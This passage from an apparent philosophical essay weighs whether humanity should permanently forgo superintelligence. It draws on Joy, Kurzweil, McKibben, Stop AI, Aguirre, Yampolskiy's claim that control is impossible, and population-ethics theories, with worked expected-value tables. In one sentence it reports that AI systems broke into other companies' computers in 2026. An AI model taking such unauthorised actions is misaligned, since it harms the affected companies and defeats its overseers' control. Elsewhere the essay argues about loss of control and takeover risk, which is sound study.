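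Joy took hope from the example of biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally after realising that terrorists or hostile states could easily copy whatever it made. An international convention followed in 1972. This precedent is weaker than Joy suggests, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. The United States was also giving up weapons it had little use for, whereas superintelligence might cure diseases. Joy was willing to forgo such benefits. He thought pursuing near-immortality would raise the risk of extinction, and that a society built on concern for other people was a better utopia to aim for.

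### Kurzweil's reply

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real and often defended Joy against people who thought them far-fetched. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he also agreed that researchers should give up some work, but he meant particular dangerous lines of research rather than whole fields. His main example was a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists should not build machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Another rule would allow self-copying machines only if they had to fetch their instructions from a secure central server.

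Kurzweil argued that the benefits and dangers of a technology usually come from the same research, so abandoning a whole field would mean telling cancer patients that nobody would develop their treatments. Nanotechnology also had no central project to shut down, since it came from many industries making things smaller. He expected a broad ban to push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

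A ban on all AI would be the kind of relinquishment he rejected, but a ban on superintelligence alone is closer to the kind he favoured, because it forbids one product and leaves people free to build AI for medicine. His warning about underground work is also less worrying while the strongest systems need enormous data centres, which terrorists don't have. But if the research that makes AI useful is the same research that leads to superintelligence, there may be no narrow line of research to give up.

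Kurzweil found some reassurance in how people had dealt with computer viruses. He estimated that viruses did less than 0.1% as much harm as computers and networks did good, because people had developed defences against them, and he expected a far more intense response to anything deadly. But designers improved those defences by studying thousands of viruses that had done limited damage. They could not learn this way from a superintelligence able to kill everyone, which might also plan around whatever defences people had.

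### Living with enough

The environmental writer Bill McKibben is concerned more with meaning than with survival. In *Enough*, his 2003 book against genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, he imagines a girl whose parents paid for genes that would make her happier. At sixteen she may be falling in love, but she can't tell whether her happiness is her own or comes from the genes they bought. If they also chose genes for intelligence, she can't even be sure that her questions are her own. A reviewer in the New York Review of Books took the "enough" of the title to mean human beings as they already are, with perhaps a few improvements.

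Someone could extend this argument to superintelligence. A mathematician might see little point in spending ten years on a problem that a machine could solve in a few hours. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, raises a similar worry in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024). He thinks that even if everything went well, machines would plan, decide and create on people's behalf, and people would be like spoiled children.

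McKibben regards physical immortality with "blackest foreboding" because he thinks moments matter only if they run out, according to *Enough Already*, Reason's hostile review of his book. This is a reason never to build superintelligence, however safe it becomes, and it conflicts with Bostrom's view that people now alive have most to gain from longer lives. The reviewer answers McKibben that anyone who found an endless life empty could end it, so there is no need to forbid it to everyone else.

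McKibben wants humanity to make the decision collectively, and he cites three societies that rejected a technology. Ming China burned its ocean-going fleet in the fifteenth century, Tokugawa Japan outlawed firearms for two centuries, and the Amish still decide together which inventions to adopt. Reason's reviewer points out that in China and Japan the rulers made the choice, to protect their own power. The Amish choose for themselves but leave their neighbours free to choose differently, and the reviewer thinks everyone should have that freedom.

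That reply is reasonable for medical treatments, but not for superintelligence. An Amish farmer who can refuse a tractor would still have to live in a world that contains a superintelligence. If anybody builds one, everybody bears the risk, so McKibben's case for a collective decision is stronger here than for most of the technologies in his book. But a permanent ban would also bind everyone, including a dying woman who would gladly take the risk.

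Having enough is also easier for people who are healthy and comfortable. Soft Machines' *Not Enough (Yet)* agrees with a surprising amount of McKibben's book, but not with his dismissal of the need for better science and technology. A ban on superintelligence alone would avoid some of this difficulty if more limited AI could still improve medicine.

### How permanent the proposed bans are

When Sanders announced his bill in September 2026, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill's summary doesn't explain why the ban should be permanent. Stop AI, a group that non-violently blocks the entrances of AI companies' offices, argues that people should never build an AGI because no experiment could show that it will never want something that leads to human extinction.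 In January 2026 the group was still demanding a permanent global ban, but on superintelligence rather than AGI.

No technology could meet this standard, since no experiment can show that anything will be safe forever. Experiments can show that a risk is probably small, and mathematical proof may sometimes give stronger assurance. The group has a stronger argument when it says that nobody could switch a superintelligence off, because then a single mistake could be final.

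Stop AI's proposal would also make it hard to discover that the ban had become unnecessary. It calls for a federal agency whose members must all believe that controlling AGI is impossible, and these officials would judge the work of any researcher who found a way to control it.

The group would first destroy every AI model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, the same threshold as the American bill's pause, and then lower the limit for neural networks to 10^12. By Aguirre's figures, a good home graphics card performs that many operations in about three thousandths of a second. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4, but even that was around a hundred million times the limit. Humanity would therefore lose far more under this rule than by forgoing superintelligence. The group compares its limit with the speed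 of IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, so it may have confused a total amount of computing with an amount per second.

Most supporters of restrictions don't ask for a permanent ban. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, denied that the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban "in the usual sense". The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* quotes him describing it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Stop AI cites a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. In a later poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought that nobody should develop it until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Neither figure measures how many people would give up superintelligence permanently.

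Aguirre's position is close to permanent renunciation, but he proposes an indefinite ban with a demanding condition for lifting it. He argues that people should not build AI that is better than humans at cognitive tasks in general: "Not now, perhaps not ever." He would indefinitely limit the computing used to train and run neural networks. An international agency could lower the limit as programming methods improved, or raise it if it had strong evidence of safety, perhaps amounting to proof. His longer essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) concentrates on AI that combines high intelligence with generality and autonomy, and it also leaves people free to go further later.

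### The claim that control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that controlling superintelligence is impossible. He argues that people can't predict everything a much more intelligent system will do, because they would need to be as intelligent as it is. They also couldn't follow a full explanation of its decisions or check all its code for errors, especially if it kept changing itself. He has compared keeping a superintelligence safe forever to building a perpetual motion machine.

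He also thinks that control and safety conflict. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. If the car obeys literally, it stops in the middle of a motorway, and the passenger has control but isn't safe. If it acts on its own view of what is good for the passenger, it might drive to a gym, and the passenger may be safe but has no control.

Neither argument proves as much as Yampolskiy wants. A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can confidently predict that the grandmaster will win, so people might know that a system would produce good results without knowing how. And most passengers would be happy with a car that pulled over at the next safe place, which requires neither total obedience nor total benevolence.

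Some arguments for impossibility draw on a theorem Henry Rice proved in 1953, which implies that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. But engineers can restrict themselves to programs designed so that their behavior can be proved, as they have done for the cores of some operating systems. Proving that a superintelligence would be good for people is much harder, partly because nobody knows how to define "good for people" mathematically, though Rice's theorem doesn't rule out finding a definition.

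Aguirre gives different reasons to expect a loss of control. Researchers don't know how to make a powerful AI care about what people want. Even if they did, an AI that was always benevolent would have to disobey people who told it to do harm. And if a company or government somehow had a perfectly obedient superintelligence, its rivals would see it as a threat to their existence and try to seize or destroy it. Of these problems, only the conflict between obedience and benevolence is a matter of logic. Researchers might learn more about alignment, and governments might create an institution they all trusted with the technology, although Aguirre sees no sign of one.

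### What impossibility would mean for humanity's potential

If Yampolskiy is right, his claim might answer the charge that forgoing superintelligence would destroy humanity's potential, meaning what humanity could achieve. If nobody could ever build a superintelligence that turned out well, a great future with one was never possible, and people would lose nothing by forgoing it. Similarly, a country that cancels its research into perpetual motion gives up no energy, because the research could never have produced any.

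Proving that control is impossible wouldn't be enough for this argument, though, because a superintelligence that nobody controlled might still treat people well. As Aguirre says, things might then go well or very badly, and it wouldn't be up to us. The argument works only if no superintelligence could be expected to turn out well, whether or not it obeyed people. That would have to be true of every possible design, not just neural networks trained by present methods, and for every later generation of researchers, including the genetically enhanced ones Yudkowsky and Soares hope for.

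Present failures can't show that superintelligence is impossible to control. The AI systems that broke into other companies' computers in 2026 are good evidence that developers can't reliably control what they have already built. But we would expect such failures whether control is impossible or merely difficult. Suppose the two are equally likely at first, and that failures by now were certain if control is impossible and 90% likely if it is difficult. The failures then raise the probability that control is impossible only from 50% to about 53%.

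Even if a good superintelligence is probably impossible, nobody can be sure. That is a reason to let later generations lift a ban, because they might learn that the pessimists were wrong. But they might also wrongly believe they had found a safe method, a mistake that a truly permanent ban would prevent. If each thirty-year generation able to lift the ban had a 1% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one would do so within a thousand years would be about 28%.

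To compare the two, let q be the probability that a good superintelligence is possible, s the chance that people with a liftable ban would then build it successfully, and m the chance that they would fatally lift the ban if it is impossible. Let v be the value of a future without superintelligence, as a share of the value of a good future with it. Extinction counts as zero. The permanent ban is better if

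(1 − q) × m × v > q × s × (1 − v)

The left side is the expected loss from a mistaken launch, and the right side is the expected gain from a successful one. With q at 10%, s at 50% and m at 28%, the result depends on how good an ordinary human future would be. If it is worth 70% as much as the best future, the expected loss is about 0.18 and the expected gain is 0.015, so renouncing superintelligence forever is better. If it is worth 10% as much, the loss is about 0.025 and the gain is 0.045, so people should keep the option open.

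Bostrom's estimates of how many lives the future could hold imply that even a one-in-a-million chance of a good superintelligence would be worth keeping. Someone who accepts those estimates would need to be nearly certain that a good superintelligence is impossible before giving it up. McKibben, who thinks human life as it is already has most of what matters, would need much less certainty.

### Torres's objection

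The philosopher Émile Torres once worked on existential risk and is now one of the field's fiercest critics. Torres thinks the standard definition of an existential catastrophe is flawed. Under that definition, if people lived on Earth with simple technology, in peace and in balance with nature, for as long as the planet could support them, their history would count as permanent stagnation because they never reached technological maturity. Bostrom puts permanent stagnation in the same category as everyone dying. Torres finds this absurd, and also dangerous because people who believe it could justify terrible risks to avoid a perfectly good future.

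Bostrom can reply that an existential catastrophe in his sense need not be bad. This answers only part of the objection, because he also thinks stagnation is about as serious as extinction. Defenders of that comparison say it concerns how much humanity would miss rather than how unhappy anyone would be. But a billion years of peaceful human life would be worth a great deal, and whether the comparison holds depends on how one values the lives of people who will never exist.

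Defenders can also appeal to history. In his reply to Joy, Kurzweil asked how many people in 2000 would want to return to the short, disease-ridden lives that nearly everyone led two centuries earlier. If people had peacefully frozen technology in 1800, they might have been content and would never have known what they were missing. This is a good reason to think that stopping can be a great loss, but it doesn't show that stopping in 1800 would have been nearly as bad as extinction.

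Ord's definition gives defenders a better answer if destroying humanity's potential is different from failing to use it. Torres's villagers, like the voters who keep declining to build superintelligence, would then have destroyed nothing as long as they could change their minds. Someone who objects to a ban that no later generation could lift need not think anything is wrong with the life Torres describes.

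## Moral theories on which forgoing superintelligence loses little

Total utilitarianism holds that an outcome is better the greater the sum of everyone's welfare. On this theory, even the future of Torres's contented villagers lacks nearly all the value it could have had, because so many more people could have lived. Many philosophers reject the theory. Suppose humanity forgoes superintelligence, ten billion people live good lives in every century for a million years, and the species then dies out painlessly. That would be 10^14 lives, nearly a thousand times as many as there have been so far. How much value this history would lack depends on whether adding more happy people makes an outcome better and, if so, whether adding still more eventually stops making it better.

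### People who never exist

In an abstract on the Queen's University website, the philosopher Owen Clifton reports that people commonly object to the utilitarian view on the grounds that we have reason to make people happy, but not to create more happy people. He adds that hardly anyone would prefer a dystopia to a utopia, even though the dystopia can contain a greater net sum of happiness, presumably if it has enough people.

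The first objection rests on what philosophers call the principle of neutrality, which holds that adding someone with a life worth living makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Many who accept it also think that adding a miserable life makes an outcome worse, and this combination is known as the procreation asymmetry. If the fact that a life would be good is no reason to create it, the people who would have lived across the galaxy lose nothing if humanity never settles it.

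Counting people who "will exist anyway" hardly changes this. In a note to *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom points out that any action with large effects on the future also changes which sperm fertilises which egg. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would alter careers, meetings and marriages. After a few generations, almost nobody alive would have existed without the ban, so it would have made almost nobody then alive worse off.

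In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) rebuts an argument that the asymmetry supports forgoing even more strongly. The argument is that some people in a very large future would be miserable, and if their misery counts against that future while everyone else's happiness counts for nothing, the larger future must be worse. This inference fails because it assumes that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad.

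In his example, Afryea lives alone with a welfare of 5. Adding Beom-seok with a welfare of 1 makes things no worse, by the principle of neutrality. It would be better if both had 4, since welfare would be more equal and the total higher. So the outcome in which both have 4 can't be worse than the one in which Afryea lives alone with 5, even though she is worse off and the only other change, adding Beom-seok, is neutral. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because the added life swallows up the harm.

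It can cancel out benefits too. Suppose Afryea rises from 5 to 6 and Beom-seok again has 1. An outcome in which both have 5 would be better than this one, but no better than Afryea existing alone with 5. So her gain and his existence together don't make the outcome better than before.

Everyone alive today might be in a position like Afryea's. Superintelligence might lengthen their lives enormously and also bring many new people into existence, and the result might be neither better nor worse than forgoing it. An opponent of superintelligence who relies on the asymmetry may therefore reach no verdict, rather than the verdict that forgoing it loses little.

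### What living people could lose

Counting only the interests of people who already exist avoids this difficulty, but it leaves open how much those people could gain. Bostrom's recent life-expectancy models rely on the possibility that they could gain centuries of life, and he had already recognized in 2003 how much this possibility matters.

Bostrom reasoned that if nobody then alive would survive to enjoy a settled universe, each of them would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. They would lose nothing if humanity never settled space. He thought extinction would be a disaster of roughly the same order as world poverty, hunger and disease, so people who held a person-affecting view should care about preventing it but not to the exclusion of everything else.

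But he also thought it unwise to assign less than about a 1% chance that some of them would survive that long. A 1% chance of a billion years of experience would be worth ten million years on average, far more than the 40 years they would otherwise be protecting.

This reasoning holds only if extra years of life keep their value. Bostrom noted that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means, so enormous resources might add little to a life. But he argued that future technology could turn resources into greater mental powers and longer lives, and that the value of these might not level off. On a person-affecting view, forgoing superintelligence loses little if it would not have greatly lengthened the lives of people alive now, if medicine could lengthen them as much without it, or if very long lives are not much better than ordinary ones.

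A ban lasting a million years would also have to be justified to later generations. Today's children will be old by the end of the century, and their grandchildren will be living under the ban. If ordinary medicine never cures ageing, billions of people in each of the ten thousand centuries would have grounds to object that superintelligence might have saved them.

### Who could object to a ban

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that a contractualist can admit only the last two, because objections have to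 come from individuals on their own behalf, and a person who never exists has no point of view from which to object.

Contractualists have even less to object to in forgoing superintelligence than in extinction, because civilisation continues and it will be a very long time before anyone is the last of the species. But a woman dying of a disease that superintelligence would have cured has an objection of the kind Finneron-Burns allows, and so does a healthy child whom a failed launch of superintelligence would kill. Contractualists usually compare such objections one against another instead of adding them up. Since both people stand to lose their lives, the theory doesn't decide between them, although it does remove the unborn from the argument.

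Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick both assume that never existing can't harm anyone. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) argue that nothing inherent in either's moral theory requires this, so possible people might have an "existential" claim to be born. If they do, a permanent ban would leave an astronomical number of claims unmet, but every couple who stop at two children would also leave some unmet. If the parents' own reasons outweigh these claims, it is hard to say why a society's reasons for a ban could not outweigh them too.

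An outcome can be bad without wronging anyone, so contractualism isn't enough to show that little would be lost. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) goes further and argues that it doesn't matter, from an impersonal standpoint, when humanity dies out. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, finds this convincing. Lenman considers the concern to have successors reasonable, but local and personal. People want somebody to come after them who will think about them and their work, much as parents want to leave behind something they value.

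A million years of successors would surely satisfy that wish, and filling other galaxies would add nothing. But if the date of extinction doesn't matter impersonally, then dying out next century is no worse from that standpoint than dying out after a million good years. Lenman can explain why people today should prefer the million years, but only by appealing to what they care about.

### Keeping what already has value

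Samuel Scheffler also starts from what people care about now. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagined someone who learns that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after their natural death. They would live just as long, but many of their projects, such as looking for a cure for cancer, might come to seem pointless. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, James Fanciullo quotes Scheffler's later view that we have reason to extend the chain of generations indefinitely "under conditions conducive to human flourishing".

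Scheffler's view does not require a growing population. If people can flourish without superintelligence, ten billion good lives a century would meet his condition for as long as they continued. But he wants the chain of generations to have no fixed end. If only superintelligence could get people away from an ageing Sun, his reasons would support building it at some point in the next billion years, once doing so no longer endangered the chain.

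The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a form of conservatism that has "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. On this view, a museum would have reason not to destroy a fine painting to make room for a slightly finer one. Frick applies the idea to humanity, which he thinks is valuable in itself because of its intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. Mogensen explains that this fits what many people seem to want, which is for humanity to go on and on, not for there to be as many people as possible at any one time.

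On a conservative view, forgoing superintelligence preserves what matters, whereas building it could transform or replace us. A conservative might not count radically altered descendants as human, and might think that even a galaxy full of magnificent digital minds would do nothing to make up for the loss of people.

The verdict holds only if humanity is valuable on the whole, since Cohen did not want to conserve unjust institutions merely because they had some good features. Mogensen doubts that humanity clearly meets this condition. He cites Robert Nozick, who wrote that after the Holocaust it would not be "a special tragedy" if humankind ended. He also observes that over the past 500 years people have driven other vertebrates to extinction at least as fast as vertebrates disappeared in the great mass extinctions. A conservative who values species might therefore object to industrial civilisation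 as much as to AI.

Cohen's conservatism favours forgoing superintelligence when applied to humanity, but it may not when applied to individual people. Each living person is also a particular, valuable thing. In the ordinary course of events, everyone now alive will die and be replaced within about a century, and superintelligence might make it possible to keep them alive.

*Unfinished Business* develops a different idea, first proposed by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, that extinction soon would be unfortunate because it would leave important business unfinished. This gives the future a value that doesn't depend on adding up welfare. A million years is enough time to finish most business, though perhaps not to understand the universe completely, if that turns out to be beyond human minds.

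### Suffering-focused theories

Forgoing superintelligence loses little or nothing on the theories discussed so far, and on some others it would be a gain. Negative utilitarians hold that an outcome with more suffering is worse, however much happiness it also contains. Karl Popper suggested something similar when he wrote that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, although he later rejected that reading. If settling space would multiply suffering, negative utilitarians should prefer that it never happen.

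Negative utilitarianism is a poor defence of a long, decent human future, though, because it implies that a future with nobody in it would be better still. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that a negative utilitarian should welcome a weapon that killed everyone painlessly. Mogensen notes that the weapon would also have to kill the animals, and that few contemporary philosophers take the theory seriously.

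David Benatar reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that coming into existence is always a harm. His reason is that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends this argument to the trillions of people who might be born if humanity survives.

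Mogensen finds the same mistake here as in the argument from the asymmetry. Benatar concedes that a life with mild pleasure and no suffering would be no worse than never existing. But a life with great happiness in its first half and slight pain in its second seems better than the mildly pleasant life. If so, it can't be worse than never existing either, despite the pain.

More moderate theories give suffering extra weight without ignoring happiness. Prioritarians, for example, think that improving a life matters more the worse that life is, so a bad life counts for more than an equally good one. On these theories, a larger future multiplies the balance of happiness and suffering, so settling the universe could turn out far better or far worse than staying on Earth.

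Some philosophers fear that the bad would outweigh the good. Digital minds would be easy to copy, and people might regard them mainly as tools. The treatment of farm animals is a discouraging precedent. American farms produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007, and many people believe such birds have lives not worth living, though two agricultural economists whom Mogensen cites disagree. *A counterargument to the argument of astronomical waste* adds that people need fairly specific conditions to thrive and have usually been better at inventing tools than at using them wisely. It concludes only that we can't predict how well distant lives will go.

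Settlement might be a disaster even if no one suffered. The economist Robin Hanson has described a future economy of emulated human minds in which copies that exist for only minutes or hours do most of the work. On critical-level utilitarianism, adding a life improves the world only if its lifetime welfare exceeds some positive threshold. Mogensen thinks these copies would probably fall below it because they exist so briefly. A critical-level utilitarian would then think each copy made the world worse, even if it was mildly contented, while a total utilitarian could approve of a galaxy of them.

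These considerations alone don't make forgoing superintelligence a gain, because factory farming and wild animal suffering could continue for all of the million years, and superintelligence might help end them. Someone whose main concern is suffering has to compare the suffering superintelligence would prevent on Earth with the suffering it would allow elsewhere.

### Two futures compared

In a numerical example, the Earth-bound future has 10^14 lives, each with 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, for a net welfare of 80. The larger future has 10^32 lives, about as many as Bostrom's estimate for biological people across the reachable universe allows. Each has 95 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, for a net welfare of 90.

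Average utilitarians judge an outcome by its total welfare divided by the number of lives. On a bounded theory, more welfare is always better, but the value approaches a ceiling. A simple version sets the value at W ÷ (W + K), where W is total welfare and K is the amount of welfare at which the value reaches half the ceiling.

| Theory | Earth-bound future | Larger future | What forgoing loses |
|---|---|---|---|
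| Total | 8 × 10^15 | 9 × 10^33 | Nearly everything |
| Average, people only | 80 | 90 | 10 points |
| Average, with 10^20 past animals at zero | 0.00008 | 90 | Nearly everything |
| Bounded, K = 10^13 | 99.9% of the ceiling | Almost 100% | About 0.1% |
| Bounded, K = 10^25 | Less than a millionth of 1% | Almost 100% | Nearly everything |
| Suffering only | −10^15 | −5 × 10^32 | Nothing: it avoids far more suffering |
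| Suffering counts ten times | −10^15 | 4.5 × 10^33 | Nearly everything |

The average view supports forgoing only if the average leaves out animals. Mogensen points out that wild animals are the vast majority of creatures with morally important interests that have ever lived on Earth. If 10^20 of them have already lived, with an average welfare of zero, then adding 10^14 human lives with a welfare of 90 would barely change the average, but adding 10^32 would raise it almost to 90. If the animals' lives were bad on average, even settlers with slightly bad lives could raise it. An average utilitarian who cares about animals may therefore agree with Bostrom.

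On a bounded theory, the loss from forgoing superintelligence depends on how soon the ceiling on value begins to matter. If K is 10^13, humanity reaches half the maximum value with 125 billion lives as good as those in the example, which is roughly the number of people who have lived so far. Another million years would then achieve nearly all the possible value, but would achieve almost none of it if K were 10^25. It's hard to think of a principled reason for choosing either number.

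In the last two rows, the result depends heavily on the weight given to suffering. If only suffering counts, the larger future is very bad, even though each person in it suffers half as much as each person in the Earth-bound one. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the larger future is very good and the Earth-bound one is bad. The larger future becomes bad only when suffering counts more than 19 times as much as happiness.

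Averaging may be more plausible for achievement than for happiness. Perfectionists value excellence in art, science and other pursuits for its own sake, and the philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that averaging this value makes more sense than adding it up. Mogensen gives the example of Francis Ford Coppola, whose career might have been a greater achievement if he had stopped making films in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*. On this view, a longer human history could be worse if later generations fell below the standard of earlier ones. Forgoing superintelligence would lose little, unless superintelligence would have helped people achieve greater things or achieved them itself in a way that counted as ours.

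### One component that keeps growing

Bostrom thinks that theories that put a ceiling on value need only be partly wrong for the loss to be astronomical. It is enough that one significant component of the good keeps growing with the number of good lives, even if others, such as diversity, grow more slowly.

Suppose the Earth-bound future is worth 100, of which 99.9 comes from goods that are already at their ceiling and 0.1 from a component that grows in proportion to total welfare. The larger future has about 10^18 times as much welfare, so that component alone would be worth about 10^17. The Earth-bound future would again be worth almost nothing by comparison.

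This is a powerful reply to someone who grants that some part of the good grows without limit. But someone with a thoroughly bounded theory denies that any part does, as does someone who thinks that adding happy people is neutral. Others could accept the unbounded part but use it only to break ties, so that no amount of it could outweigh the things they care about more.

Some people find it plausible that extra happy lives matter less and less when there are already very many, while each additional victim of torture is as bad as the last. On such a theory, multiplying by the number of possible future lives, as Bostrom does, would imply that almost any settled universe is a catastrophe.

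### Uncertainty about which theory is right

Few people are certain of any of these theories, and Mogensen thinks judgements about the value of the future should take account of this uncertainty. One way is to treat moral theories like empirical hypotheses and weight each theory's verdict by the theory's probability. Bostrom's conclusion then seems to follow even if total utilitarianism is unlikely, because so much is at stake if it is true.

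Someone might give 20% probability to total utilitarianism, 10% to the view that only suffering counts, and 70% to theories on which the Earth-bound future is worth nine-tenths as much as the larger one. If a unit of welfare counts the same on every theory, the values under total utilitarianism outweigh all the others, and forgoing superintelligence is a nearly total loss.

But there is no agreed way to compare amounts of value across theories. One alternative is to score outcomes under each theory from 0 for the worst available to 1 for the best, so that no theory dominates just because its numbers are bigger. If the available outcomes are immediate extinction, the Earth-bound future and the larger future, they score about 0.10, 0.73 and 0.90. Forgoing superintelligence loses 0.17 and extinction loses 0.80, so the same person with the same doubts would now think forgoing it was about a fifth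 as bad as extinction.

That is still a considerable loss, though it would be smaller if they took suffering-focused theories more seriously. Not everyone accepts the method, either. Mogensen notes that some philosophers deny that uncertainty about morality affects what we ought to do.

### Keeping the option open

Someone unsure which moral theory is right might prefer to leave the decision open. As long as humanity can still build superintelligence, later generations can do so if they discover that additional happy lives matter greatly, and abstain if they discover the opposite. This option value is a reason against an irreversible ban, but a much weaker objection to a society that goes without superintelligence for a million years and could change its mind at any time.

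It also counts against building too soon. A civilisation that had sent self-replicating probes to other galaxies could not easily call them back if it later concluded that the minds they carried were suffering. For someone torn between total utilitarianism and a suffering-focused theory, settling the universe may be harder to reverse than forgoing superintelligence.

The value of keeping the option open also depends on how later generations would use it. Ord says his optimism is about "potential, not prophecy". Mogensen replies that pessimists might agree about the potential but prophesy that humanity will squander it. Suppose a well-settled universe would be worth 100, a badly settled one −300, and staying on Earth about 0. If later generations are certain to settle space, leaving the option open is worthwhile only if there is more than a 75% chance that they will do it well. For someone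 who thinks the chance is lower, the permanence of a ban is a reason to support it.

Option value also does little for people now alive. They can't wait for moral philosophers to agree, and if only superintelligence could have saved them from ageing, they will die without benefiting from a later decision to build it.

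## Whether humanity's potential depends on superintelligence

How much humanity would lose by never building superintelligence depends on what people could achieve without it. Even a total utilitarian might think a permanent ban cost little if people could cure ageing and settle other stars by other means. The claim that humanity's potential depends on superintelligence can mean any of three things:

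- Superintelligence is part of technological maturity, so a humanity that can't build it is immature by definition.
- People need superintelligence to achieve other things that matter, and would never achieve them otherwise.
- People could achieve those things anyway, but superintelligence would bring them sooner.

The claim about definitions holds on Bostrom's account, because he expects a mature civilisation to be superintelligent or to have superintelligent advisers. But this is no evidence of how bad a ban would be. A librarian could define a complete library as one that owns a particular rare book. If the book burned, the library would be incomplete forever, but how much its readers lost would depend on what was in the book and whether they could learn it elsewhere.

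If superintelligence only brings things sooner, a permanent ban has the same effect as a delay. Suppose superintelligence would cure ageing in 2050, and ordinary scientists would do so in 2500. The ban would deprive many generations of the chance to live longer, but everyone born after 2500 would live just as long either way. So unless a permanent ban counts as a loss of humanity's potential by definition, it destroys most of that potential only if people need superintelligence to achieve it.

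Speed can turn into need when there is a deadline, such as an asteroid that would arrive before people had learned to deflect it.

Humanity's need for superintelligence can also be a matter of probability. Suppose humanity now has a 60% chance of a great future, and would still have a 20% chance if it gave up superintelligence forever, because it might get there another way. If every other future is worth nothing, giving up superintelligence loses two-thirds of the expected value. On Greaves's definition, that loss is an existential catastrophe if a "large fraction" means 50%, but not if it means 90%. Someone who says that forgoing superintelligence is nearly as bad as extinction therefore has to show that the alternatives would almost certainly fail.

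### Ageing and disease

No known law of nature requires people to age as fast as they do. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, so a large mammal's body can last much longer than a human's. Researchers might learn to repair or replace whatever wears out, one organ or process at a time, using specialised AI to predict how molecules behave.

People might be able to solve the problem even if it is too complicated for any one person to understand, just as they build airliners although nobody understands every part of one. The bigger difficulty is time, because a trial that shows whether a treatment gives people an extra fifty years could take more than fifty years. The wait would be terrible for the patients who die during it, but it would only delay the cure.

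Brain emulation would be another way around the problem, because software doesn't wear out as bodies do. Bostrom thinks minds running on computers could have unlimited lifespans. People disagree about whether an emulation would be the same person as the patient or only a copy, and a superintelligence might not be able to settle the question.

### Natural disasters

People have already taken the first steps towards protecting the Earth from asteroids. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid, and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Deflecting a much bigger asteroid would take more warning and more force, but it's a familiar kind of engineering problem.

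Nobody knows how to stop a supervolcano from erupting, but people could prepare for the cold years afterwards by storing food and learning to produce more of it without sunlight. Humanity can avoid extinction without preventing every disaster, as long as enough people survive to rebuild.

### Space settlement

Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is travelling fast enough to cover the distance to the nearest star in about 75,000 years. A ship that reached 1% of the speed of light could cross the whole galaxy in about ten million years. Both times are short compared with how long the Earth may remain habitable. Settlers could therefore travel slowly, but they would need machines that keep working for thousands of years and some way to have living people at the destination.

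People might reach other stars in ships where many generations live and die on the way, or send frozen embryos with robots to raise the children. Emulated people would be easier to send, since they would need no food or air. Self-replication doesn't in itself require thought, since bacteria do it, but a self-replicating probe of the kind Bostrom describes must also cope with surprises by itself, because a question sent home from even the nearest star would take more than eight years to get an answer. That seems to require capable and independent AI, but not necessarily AI that is smarter than everybody on Earth.

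The argument that people need superintelligence is hardest to dismiss for this goal. Nobody has built a closed habitat that supports people for even a decade, let alone a thousand years. The claim that people could eventually build one without superintelligence is a guess, but a less bold guess than the claim that they never could.

### Coordination

Some people hope superintelligence would help humanity avoid war and manage dangerous technologies. It might design fairer agreements or reliably check that everyone was keeping them. More limited AI could do some of this too, for example by searching satellite images for hidden weapons factories. Politics can also achieve a good deal without AI. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, but they have been at peace since then and now share a currency.

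Keeping peace between neighbours for seventy or eighty years is much easier than keeping it everywhere for a million years. But a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence would also require extraordinary coordination. Anyone who thinks people can't coordinate without superintelligence should therefore doubt that they could give it up forever.

### When the substitute is also superintelligence

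Some of these alternatives are meant to make the ban bearable but might themselves violate it. An emulated scientist running a thousand times faster than a biological brain would do a century's thinking in about five weeks. A million such scientists working together would surpass any human research institute, and might count as a superintelligence even if none of them was cleverer than the person it was copied from.

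Emulation would also be difficult to police, because inspectors might find it hard to tell a few emulated people from a forbidden training run. Bostrom assumes that a brain performs about 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, a single emulation running at normal speed would perform 10^24 operations in about four months. That is the most the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow for training an AI system.

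Specialised AI raises a similar problem. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins is clearly not a superintelligence. But if engineers built a superhuman system for every science, and another to choose among them, the collection might be superintelligent even though each part was narrow.

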